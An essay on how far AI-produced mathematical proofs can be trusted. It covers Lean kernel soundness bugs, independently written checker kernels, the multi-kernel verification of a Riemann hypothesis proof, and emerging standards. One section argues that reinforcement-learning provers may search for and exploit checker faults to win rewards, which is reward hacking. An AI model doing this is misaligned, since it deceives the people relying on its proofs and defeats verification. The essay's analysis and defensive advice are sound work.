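Ramana Kumar produced the Collatz "disproof" with the help of AI and published it on July 25, 2026. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that should be impossible to prove in Lean. Anyone who can prove "False" can prove every other statement. For example, if 0 = 1, then multiplying by 5 and by 7 gives 0 = 5 and 0 = 7, so 5 = 7. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan reported the fault, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

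The fault concerned inductive types, which are kinds of data defined by how to build them. The natural numbers, for example, are built by starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 1. In a nested inductive type, the type being defined appears inside another type. A family tree, for instance, can be a person together with a list of smaller family trees. The kernel handles such a definition by constructing a simpler auxiliary type. In some unusual definitions, this construction dropped part of the original before the kernel had checked it. Someone could put something meaningless in that part and derive a contradiction.

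An ordinary proof could not trigger the fault, because Lean's front end, which processes what a user types, does the missing check itself. Bypassing that check takes metaprogramming, writing a program that generates definitions or proofs. The fault was therefore very unlikely to have affected existing proofs by accident. Since then, a newer kernel called con-leche, which comes with its own proof of consistency, has checked all of Mathlib.

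Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura rejects this because someone determined to cheat could also edit Lean's compiled files or its memory directly. The kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself, and it should run as a separate process that the author's code cannot reach.

Paulson concludes instead that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle's and HOL Light's developers construct inductive types outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction. This is tedious, but it leaves less code to trust. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness. His argument is a convincing reason to keep kernels small, and Lean's developers are now working on simpler ones, but it is less helpful to someone who already has 17 million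 lines of Lean to check.

### A fault that the axiom report reveals

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. It relied on Lean's native evaluation, a faster way to prove the result of a calculation. Normally Lean's kernel works through a calculation using the rules of the logic. With native evaluation, Lean compiles the calculation, runs it as an ordinary program and accepts the answer.

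The two methods disagreed about one operation that extracts part of a text. In an extreme case, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text and the compiled program gave the whole original. Both answers had proofs, so together they implied that an empty text equaled a nonempty one. Fermat's Last Theorem followed from this contradiction.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* stresses that the kernel was not at fault. Native evaluation adds an axiom that, in effect, the compiled program gave the right answer, and the axiom report for the fake proof lists it alongside the three standard axioms. A reader who accepts only those three would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers fixed the memory problem about three hours after the report and the remaining disagreement five days after it.

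### Why proofs by AI raise the stakes

An AI system trained to get proofs accepted might respond to a lemma it cannot prove by searching Lean's source code for a bug, which mathematicians do not usually do, because its training rewards whatever the checker accepts. In the lecture *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura (2026) warned that "Reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut." Suppose only one attempt in ten million triggers a fault in the checker. A person who makes a few thousand attempts in a career will almost certainly never encounter it, but a training run with a billion attempts would trigger it about 100 times. Each time, the system would receive the reward for a correct proof, which would make it more likely to use the fault again.

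*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* explains that a Lean file can change how Lean processes the rest of the file and can run arbitrary programs while Lean reads it. This gives an AI system many opportunities to exploit faults in the checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from attempts to mislead, and recommends stronger checks for the second kind. An AI-written proof should get the stronger checks even if nobody intended to cheat, because an AI system can learn to exploit a fault without being asked.

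AI is good at finding these faults. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find another soundness bug in the kernel, which Lean's developers fixed on July 22, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found several more with an AI specialized in cybersecurity, and Trail of Bits was using GPT-5.6 to review code when it found the text fault. At least Selsam and Trail of Bits were looking for bugs, so their discoveries are not examples of an AI cheating while it tried to prove a theorem. The Collatz case is harder to classify because Kumar could not rule out that the model had seen a public report of a bug that its proof used.

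### How independent are the other kernels?

To check a proof with another kernel, someone first compiles the source code, to avoid relying on compiled files that may not match it. They then export Lean's record of the proof as plain data, which contains no program for Lean to run and so cannot interfere with the checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the four additional kernels that now come with Lean.

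| Kernel | Language | Relation to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Also has a hardened version that stops if it detects memory corruption |
| lean4lean | Lean | Follows the official kernel closely |
| nanoda | Rust | Written separately by Chris Bailey |
| con-leche | Lean | Separate program with a proof of consistency |
| con-ron | Rust | Translation of con-leche |

The July fault shows why these relations matter. The program lean4lean had the same fault because its author had carried over the official kernel's treatment of inductive types. Nanoda, which was written separately, did not have it. But a week-old version of nanoda still accepted the Collatz proof, because an unrelated bug happened to make it wrongly accept the part that the official kernel never checked. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug.

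If two kernels each had an independent 1% chance of accepting an invalid proof, both would accept it only once in 10,000 times. This reasoning suits accidental errors, but not a system that keeps searching until both kernels accept. Such a system needs one proof that exploits a fault in each kernel, as the Collatz proof did. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore advises anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

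Two days before de Moura's postmortem, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error missed by a proof assistant's kernel. The postmortem describes several such cases, since nanoda caught all the other faults Selsam found. These were test cases rather than published theorems, but they show that a second kernel can be useful.

Claude wrote the con-leche kernel under Joachim Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that everything the kernel accepts can be interpreted as true statements about sets. "False" has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it if set theory is consistent and the program runs as written. This protection does not depend on two programmers making different mistakes, but it does require some assumption about consistency, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove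 its own consistency.

This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A fault in the kernel could have let through a mistake in that proof, but this would make con-leche unsafe only if con-leche also had a bug that the mistake concealed. A more ordinary risk is a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Rust's compiler and runtime are unlikely to have the same bug.

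A kernel cannot check whether the theorem proved is the intended one, but a tool called comparator handles part of this problem. A person writes a challenge file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and the author supplies a solution. In de Moura's example, the challenge requires a number and a proof that it is greater than 37, and the solution supplies 38 and a proof. Comparator confirms that the solution proves the statement in the challenge, using only permitted axioms, and has a kernel check the proof. This catches an author who secretly changes a definition, but someone still has to check that the challenge is right. Comparator also did not protect against the July fault when it used only the official kernel.

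### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

In *Cheating detection in Lean?*, Baliuka (2023) asked how to detect cheating if someone claimed a prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis with millions of lines of Lean. The question became practical on November 20, 2026, when Alpöge released his 17-million-line proof. The Lean code was the only complete proof available, so a fault in Lean would have mattered more than it would have for Fermat's Last Theorem, which already had a prose proof.

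The statement was the easy part because Mathlib already had one that experts had examined carefully. It excludes the trivial zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on) and the number 1. Excluding 1 is a technicality, since the zeta function is infinite there but Lean requires every function to have a value at every point.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo each compiled all 175,187 files. The table combines their checks with those described in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities.

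| Way a wrong proof could pass | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden assumption | Axiom report | Only the three standard axioms |
| A different statement | Comparison with a file that imports only Mathlib | Exact match, using two tools |
| An altered copy of Mathlib | Comparison with the official compiled files | All 8,322 files identical |
| Code that interferes with Lean | Checking an export that contains no program | Accepted |
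| A fault in the official kernel | nanoda, con-leche, lean4lean and others | Accepted |
| A fault in one computer | Compiling the code again elsewhere | Dozens of people got the same export |

The proof used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the fault Trail of Bits had found. But the axiom report lists no fourth axiom, so the proof does not use native evaluation and cannot have relied on the disagreement about text.

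*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that checking the proof's 61.6-gigabyte export took nanoda only about 28 minutes on a large machine and con-leche a little over three. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean initially declined the proof because they did not support one of its inductive types, but a newer version of con-leche accepted it. lean4lean reached its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Neither problem indicated an error in the proof, because the checkers had stopped without finding an invalid step.

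Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, an AI tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof. Readers don't have to trust Claude's report of the results, though, because the verdicts come from the kernels and both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the checks. Many people had already compiled the code for themselves.

The proof could still be wrong only if several separately written checkers accepted the same invalid step, despite the consistency proof for con-leche, or if set theory were inconsistent. Neither possibility is a serious reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis in particular. An inconsistency in set theory would undermine most other theorems too.

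### What the shorter version added

Alpöge had predicted that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". On November 25, five days after his announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, again working with Claude. It was less than 1/200 the length of the original. They also posted a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Both prove the same five theorems, which include the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

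In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 794 files of the compact edition compiled. Comparator confirmed the five statements and ran six kernels, including the hardened version of the official one. All six accepted the proof after five hours. Rubinstein's computer cluster did not allow the sandbox that normally isolates the code, but Sutherland's runs inside the sandbox gave the same result.

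The six acceptances are closer to three independent checks, because two of the kernels are versions of the official one, lean4lean follows it closely, and con-ron is a translation of con-leche. The shorter proof is not independent of the longer one either, because Sernau's group rewrote the existing argument instead of finding a new one. But the rewriting would probably have disturbed any step that passed only because of an obscure fault in a checker. It also made the checks much easier for other people to repeat.

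De Moura says the current way of running external kernels will not work for the largest projects. One of these already has more than 50 million lines, and some members of the Lean community are proposing libraries of over a billion. At that size, checkers would need to recheck only what had changed instead of starting again each time.

Even 76,000 lines of Lean are hard to learn from. Rubinstein has been writing a prose guide to the proof with the help of several AI systems. The November 22 draft has 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements, none of which it fully proves.

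## Which lessons from repaired human proofs apply to AI-produced proofs?

Dozens of people compiled the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and several separately written kernels accepted it. Most AI proofs get far less attention. When a reader finds a gap in one of them, mathematicians may be able to repair it, as they did with Wiles's proof, or they may find a counterexample to the result, as they did with Plemelj's. Human cases help predict which will happen only where AI authors resemble human ones.

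### How far should a gap lower belief in the theorem?

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a careful reader finds a gap in 30% of the proofs of true theorems and in 90% of the supposed proofs of false ones. Every supposed proof of a false theorem has a flaw, but this reader misses it in one in ten of them.

Whether a theorem is probably true after a reader finds a gap in its proof depends on how often its author is right. Among 100 theorems by an author who is right nine times in ten, a reader might find gaps in the proofs of 27 of the 90 true theorems and 9 of the 10 false ones. Of the 36 theorems with gaps, 27 are true, so a gap should lower belief in one of this author's theorems from 90% to 75%. If another author is right half the time and the reader finds gaps at the same rates, 15 of the 50 true theorems and 45 of the 50 false ones will have gaps, so a gap should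 lower belief from 50% to 25%.

| Belief before reading | After the reader finds a gap | After the reader finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 75% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.99% |

The last row roughly describes a theorem with a well-checked formal proof. A gap in the accompanying paper is then a problem for people who want to use the paper's argument, but it gives little reason to doubt the theorem.

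Bergman's reviews show a similar drop with real papers. Of all the papers, 87% had no reported false result, compared with 61% of those in which he found an error.

The 30% in the example also depends on the author. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, Calegari (2026) credits OpenAI's October papers with "some tremendous ideas" but calls them "atrociously written" and says that some are wrong. If the writing is so bad that a reader gets stuck in 80% of the proofs of true theorems, getting stuck lowers the reader's belief in the theorem only from 50% to 47%. The eleven OpenAI preprints in which *OSVerify* found mistakes fit this pattern, since all their main conclusions held after revision. A mistake in such a paper is a good reason not to rely on the text, but a weaker reason to doubt the theorem.

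The starting figure depends on the problem as well as the author. Most mathematicians believed Fermat's Last Theorem before 1993 for reasons unrelated to Wiles. An AI proof of a conjecture that people have tested for decades also starts with a higher figure. A lemma that the AI made up for the proof doesn't, because nobody has tested it, and a counterexample to a widely believed conjecture starts with a lower one.

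A repair should raise confidence in a theorem, but by less if the author could easily produce a plausible repair for a false one. Suppose an AI system can produce plausible repairs for 60% of false theorems and 90% of true ones. If confidence in a theorem had fallen to 25%, a plausible repair would raise it only to 33%. The repair of Tang's proof looked fine to three AI reviewers and then failed, which shows why a quick new draft shouldn't raise confidence much. Once Lean accepts the repaired theorem, though, the speed of the repair no longer matters.

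### How AI authors differ from human ones

The most obvious difference is volume. Even at one paper a week, a specialist would need almost 14 years to check OpenAI's 722 papers. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) compares two rates. A company can produce claims at a rate equal to its budget divided by the cost of one claim, while specialists can judge them at a rate equal to their free hours divided by the hours each claim needs. AI has reduced the cost of a claim (to less than $2,000 of computing per problem for the ten results OpenAI announced in August), but the number of specialists in a small field hardly changes.

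One of the main reasons famous theorems survived gaps in their proofs is that somebody cared enough to spend years on a repair. Nobody will do that for hundreds of new AI-proved theorems at once, so a flawed paper in a field with few active researchers may be neither repaired nor refuted.

The author of an AI-produced proof also loses less if it is false. A mathematician who announces a false proof of a major conjecture may spend years recovering from the embarrassment. In Proofs and Prompts, Friedman points out that the October papers name only "OpenAI" as their author, although the company employs mathematicians. No individual's reputation depends on any one paper, and three bad papers out of 722 look like a good result. The company still risks its reputation. Retraction Watch reported the withdrawals within two days of the release, and an obscure author's mistake rarely gets such quick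 coverage.

Track records could be more informative for AI than for people. Kallel and El Louadi complain that nobody can work out a success rate from OpenAI's August announcement, because it gave no count of the problems its model had tried and failed to solve. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company did give a figure for the October release, of about 4,000 problems. Human mathematicians never publish such a number. One could also give a model several hundred statements, half of them false, and count how many false ones it "proves". Nobody can run that experiment on a mathematician like Wiles. But outsiders would need access to the model, and OpenAI used an internal one.

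### Who answers the referee?

Katz found the gap in Wiles's proof by e-mailing him questions. A referee of an AI proof can question the model at any hour, as often as needed. But its answers may be fluent but wrong, and it may produce an argument for a false step as readily as for a true one. Two OpenAI results from 2026 show how much difference it makes when people take over the author's role.

In May, OpenAI announced a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Mathematicians expected the largest possible number of pairs to grow only slightly faster than n, but OpenAI's model found arrangements where the number exceeds this by a factor of a fixed power of n. The same day, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin posted a shorter version of the proof that they had checked, and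 traced its main ideas to earlier work in number theory. Readers with questions about the proof could then ask any of these five experts. Sawin later gave an explicit value for the power.

The August results came with Lean proofs, which the May result did not have when it appeared. One of the August results is the counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture. Within a day, a critic claimed that the groups in it failed the conjecture's requirement that every element except the identity have infinitely many conjugates. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the claim, and others found an apparent error in the critic's group theory. The critic's institution seemed to exist only as a website, and the critique seemed to be machine-written. Some participants asked language models who was right. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the dispute was still open four weeks later, and no specialist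 had publicly explained what the formal statement meant.

That statement is 223 lines long. Across the August release, the proof files are 379 times as large as the statement files, so the statements were short enough to read. But they were hard to check because OpenAI had written its own definitions, 22 for the Connes statement and 218 altogether, instead of using Mathlib's. To check the Connes definitions, a reader has to know both Lean and von Neumann algebras, the subject of the conjecture. OpenAI's records list the release as reviewed by AI agents.

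Kallel and El Louadi conclude that machine checking shifts the work to people who judge what statements mean. They may be right, but two results are limited evidence, and far more mathematicians can follow an argument about points in the plane than one about von Neumann algebras. The Connes case has also become clearer since August, when at least three independent AI counterexamples from different companies were already circulating. Researchers have since confirmed that the conjecture is false. A second proof helped settle the dispute between the American and Japanese topologists, and AI makes second proofs easier to produce, but these are good evidence only if the systems producing them don't share the same mistake.

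A proof divided into separate lemmas is easier to repair, whether a human or an AI wrote it. AI gives mathematicians a large advantage over those of 1993, because someone who suspects a lemma can ask for a formal proof of that lemma alone. They will often get an answer in hours, since even OpenAI's whole Navier–Stokes proof took less than a day to check. A failed attempt is much less informative than a success, because the lemma may be false or the system may not be good enough to prove it.

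### Is a proof that nobody understands worth having?

Richard De Millo and Richard Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper on the social process of proof, returned to the subject in November 2026 with *The Industrialization of Noise*. They call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They object that formal statements may be wrong, that somebody has to check the checker, and that an unreadable proof is useless even if it is correct.

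For problems with statements, De Millo and Lipton again use the example of Euler's formula for solids. Euler had no definition that excluded a cube with a hollow inside, for which V − E + F is 4 instead of 2, and mathematicians needed about another hundred years to find a good one. De Millo and Lipton expect the same trouble with every interesting formal theorem, and predict that formal provers "will always report FAILED" on them. This was already untrue when they wrote it, because Anthropic had announced its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. Their example also weakens their argument. Euler could state the formula in prose without defining a solid precisely, but anyone who states it in Lean has to define a solid first, and can then test the definition on a hollow cube.

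Kallel and El Louadi have a better argument for the same worry, which they take from the philosopher James Fetzer. A machine can check that a formal statement means the same as an informal question only if someone first writes the question formally. Someone must then check whether that version is faithful, and the problem repeats until a person simply judges that it is. The argument is correct, but the judgment need not be difficult, and people don't have to repeat it for every theorem. Once experts have examined a Mathlib definition, thousands of theorems can use it. The argument is therefore a strong objection to 218 private definitions, but only a weak objection to formal proof in general.

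De Millo and Lipton cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, which showed that a compiler can put a hidden fault into a program whose source code looks clean. They argue that a reader of a Lean proof must trust the compiler, the kernel and the AI's reasoning. The compiler and kernel do pose small risks, but the reader doesn't need to trust the AI's reasoning, because the kernel checks the finished proof however it was found. De Millo and Lipton also fear that a single false theorem in a shared library would let people prove anything. But such a theorem could enter only through a fault in the kernel, and people can recheck the library with kernels written in other languages. A bad definition is more likely to spread unnoticed, because it causes no contradiction and only changes what later theorems mean.

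Their last objection is the most persuasive. They write that a machine-checked proof conveys a single bit, verified or not verified, and that its usefulness is "effectively zero" if a graduate student can't learn a technique from it. The history of repairs supports part of this. Taylor and Wiles gave number theory the auxiliary-prime method because they understood why the Euler system had failed, and others could then read their paper. Buzzard, who supports formal proof, made a similar point about the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem.

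But knowing only that a theorem is true can matter a great deal to someone who relies on it. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but the guarantee that it always works depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. That guarantee is now unconditional, and nobody has to understand Alpöge's proof to benefit from it. De Millo and Lipton say that mathematicians don't in practice go through the literature removing "if" clauses, which may be true, but mathematicians can at least stop adding new ones. Some people care most about this side of mathematics, including Hales, who says that what matters to him is its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization."

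AI proofs are not always unreadable. Calegari found tremendous ideas in the papers, and five mathematicians rewrote the unit-distance proof in a day. Good ideas are often explained badly in mathematics, and other people can fix the explanation if they have the time.

Friedman has a different complaint. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he does not know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. The kind of doubt he has in mind teaches a person something and can convince them in a way that a Lean certificate cannot. In an example he takes from the mathematician David Bessis, people try to picture a straight line that crosses a circle in three places, and their failure convinces them that two is the maximum.

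Hales could reply that hardly anyone meets this standard. As the Simons Foundation notes, mathematicians already rely on authors and journals they trust, and most who cite Fermat's Last Theorem have never worked through its proof. Anyone with a large enough computer can also repeat Lean's check, whereas a referee's report is normally confidential. Friedman is right about what it takes to understand a theorem, but his standard is a poor test of whether other people may rely on it. Buzzard, writing on Xena, takes a position between the two. He thinks that Lean code carries an important signal, but that readers of AI-written code have to run some tests before they can use it.

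Some of the disagreement is about what mathematics is for. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, argues that solving problems was a good stand-in for the deeper goals of the subject while proofs were scarce, but has become a misleading one now that they are abundant. De Millo and Lipton think this misdescribes the past, since mathematicians have long honored second proofs, such as the elementary proof of the prime number theorem that Erdős and Atle Selberg found half a century after the first. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, also resists a narrow view of what mathematicians do, and finds the community's reaction to AI mostly encouraging. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI could "solve" mathematics in the way people say it has solved chess and Go. Calegari answers that even solving every problem in the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures linking number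 theory to other fields, would not solve number theory, just as the periodic table did not solve chemistry.

### Standards for AI proofs

The broadest set of standards is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group convened by Jim Portegies published on June 2. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, give precise references and supply formal proofs where feasible. Human authors alone are responsible for correctness, and nobody should credit an AI system as an author. For results obtained with AI, professional organizations might require a human description of the central arguments, formal verification when appropriate, or outside review before submission.

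OpenAI's October release, published four months after the declaration, met few of these standards. It appeared in a public code repository instead of a journal, with a company as the author. But the declaration has no means of enforcement, and its phrase "when appropriate" leaves the hardest question unanswered. The declaration says that many journals and publishers already have rules on disclosing AI use, and it asks mathematical societies to lead in developing rules on reviewing and authorship.

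De Millo and Lipton suggest that an AI company could pick one theorem and send somebody to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts for talks, to explain it and take questions. This would put a person's reputation at stake and give referees someone to ask. But a talk would be a weak test of correctness. Wiles's lectures in Cambridge convinced an audience of specialists, and Katz found the gap only when he read the manuscript.

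The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives five checks for formal proofs. The code must be in a proper project that records which versions of Lean and Mathlib it uses, and the project must compile. The compiled part must include the file with the main theorem, and the proof must use only the three standard axioms. The theorem must also be the one the author claims to have proved. If Mathlib does not already contain the statement, a Lean expert must confirm that it matches the claim.

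Among these checks, the axiom report would have caught a mistake in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system that writes Lean proofs. In April 2025 a reader noticed that some of the system's proofs were invalid. The proofs used an old version of Lean in which a failed search command could insert the placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing step without warning.

Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, started a discussion of what the guidance lacked. He would not forbid authors to assume an earlier theorem as an extra axiom, but thinks each one doubles the difficulty of trusting a proof. Timothy Chow replied that checking whether a Lean statement matches the original is not easy even for a famous conjecture, and is considerably harder for a lemma in a preprint, where an ordinary referee will struggle. Elliot Glazer thought the best advice for such a referee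 was probably still to consult a Lean expert.

The Palomar registry, which opened in August 2026, automates some of this work. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, compares it to a preprint server for Lean proofs. Authors submit a short file with the statement, a file with the proof, and a plain-language description. The comparator program checks that the proof matches the statement, and a language model judges whether the statement matches the description. Tao stresses that this falls well short of peer review. According to the notes to a sample project on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, a successful check also does not establish significance, novelty or fidelity to a source. The language model's judgment is the weak step, as the AI reviewers in Meta's textbook project showed.

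Other proposals would give this role to a named person. *Definition of a peer-reviewed formalization*, by the GitHub user loefflerd, would reserve the term for code that an independent, named Lean expert has judged satisfactory. Kallel and El Louadi want journals to record who compared the formal statement with the informal one, and to credit that person and, if possible, pay them. They also want AI companies to report how many problems they attempted, how they chose them, what the failures cost, and which definitions do not come from a library that experts have examined.

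Some authors already disclose a lot about how their proofs were checked. AI agents produced the proofs, text and Lean code of *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026). Its human author reports having read the main text in full, reviewed the proofs in the appendix and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. The author also lists which cited results have no formal proof. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) has 1.9 million lines of Lean, too many to read in full. Its authors rely on the kernel to check the proof and take responsibility for the theorem, the definitions and the imported results.

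### What to ask before relying on an AI proof

If there is only a prose proof, the reader needs to know a good deal about where it came from.

- How many problems did the system try, and how often has it been right on similar ones?
- Which parts has a specialist read line by line? "Experts have looked at it" may mean only that they liked the strategy, as in June 1993.
- Does somebody answer questions about individual steps, and do the answers stand up?
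- Does the proof rely on other recent AI papers, and has anyone checked those?
- What happens in the extreme cases of the steps that look routine? Try zero, the empty set, or a ball hidden behind a line.
- If there was a repair, has someone reread every later step that uses the repaired part?

In a partly formalized proof, all of these questions apply to the part still in prose, and some others apply to the part in Lean.

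- Does the code prove the main theorem, or only a lemma or a corollary?
- What does it assume? An extra axiom appears in the axiom report, but a hypothesis does not, because it is part of the statement. A theorem that begins "if the results of Smith's paper hold" can have a perfectly clean report.
- Do the two parts fit together? If the prose needs a bound with m + 4 derivatives and the code proves one with m + 5, there is a gap between them.

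With a fully formalized proof, the history of the AI system matters much less, and most of the questions are about the statement.

- Has someone other than the author compiled the code from source, and does the report list only the three standard axioms?
- Have up-to-date versions of separately written kernels accepted it?
- Who has compared the statement with the informal theorem, including every definition that does not come from Mathlib?
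- Are "for every" and "there is" in the right order? Kallel and El Louadi cite a criticism of the formal Kepler theorem, which allows a different error constant c for each arrangement of balls. A single constant for all arrangements would be a stronger result, although Kepler's claim about density follows either way.
- Do you need only the theorem, or also an argument or a lemma from the paper? For anything beyond the formal statements, go back to the questions about prose.
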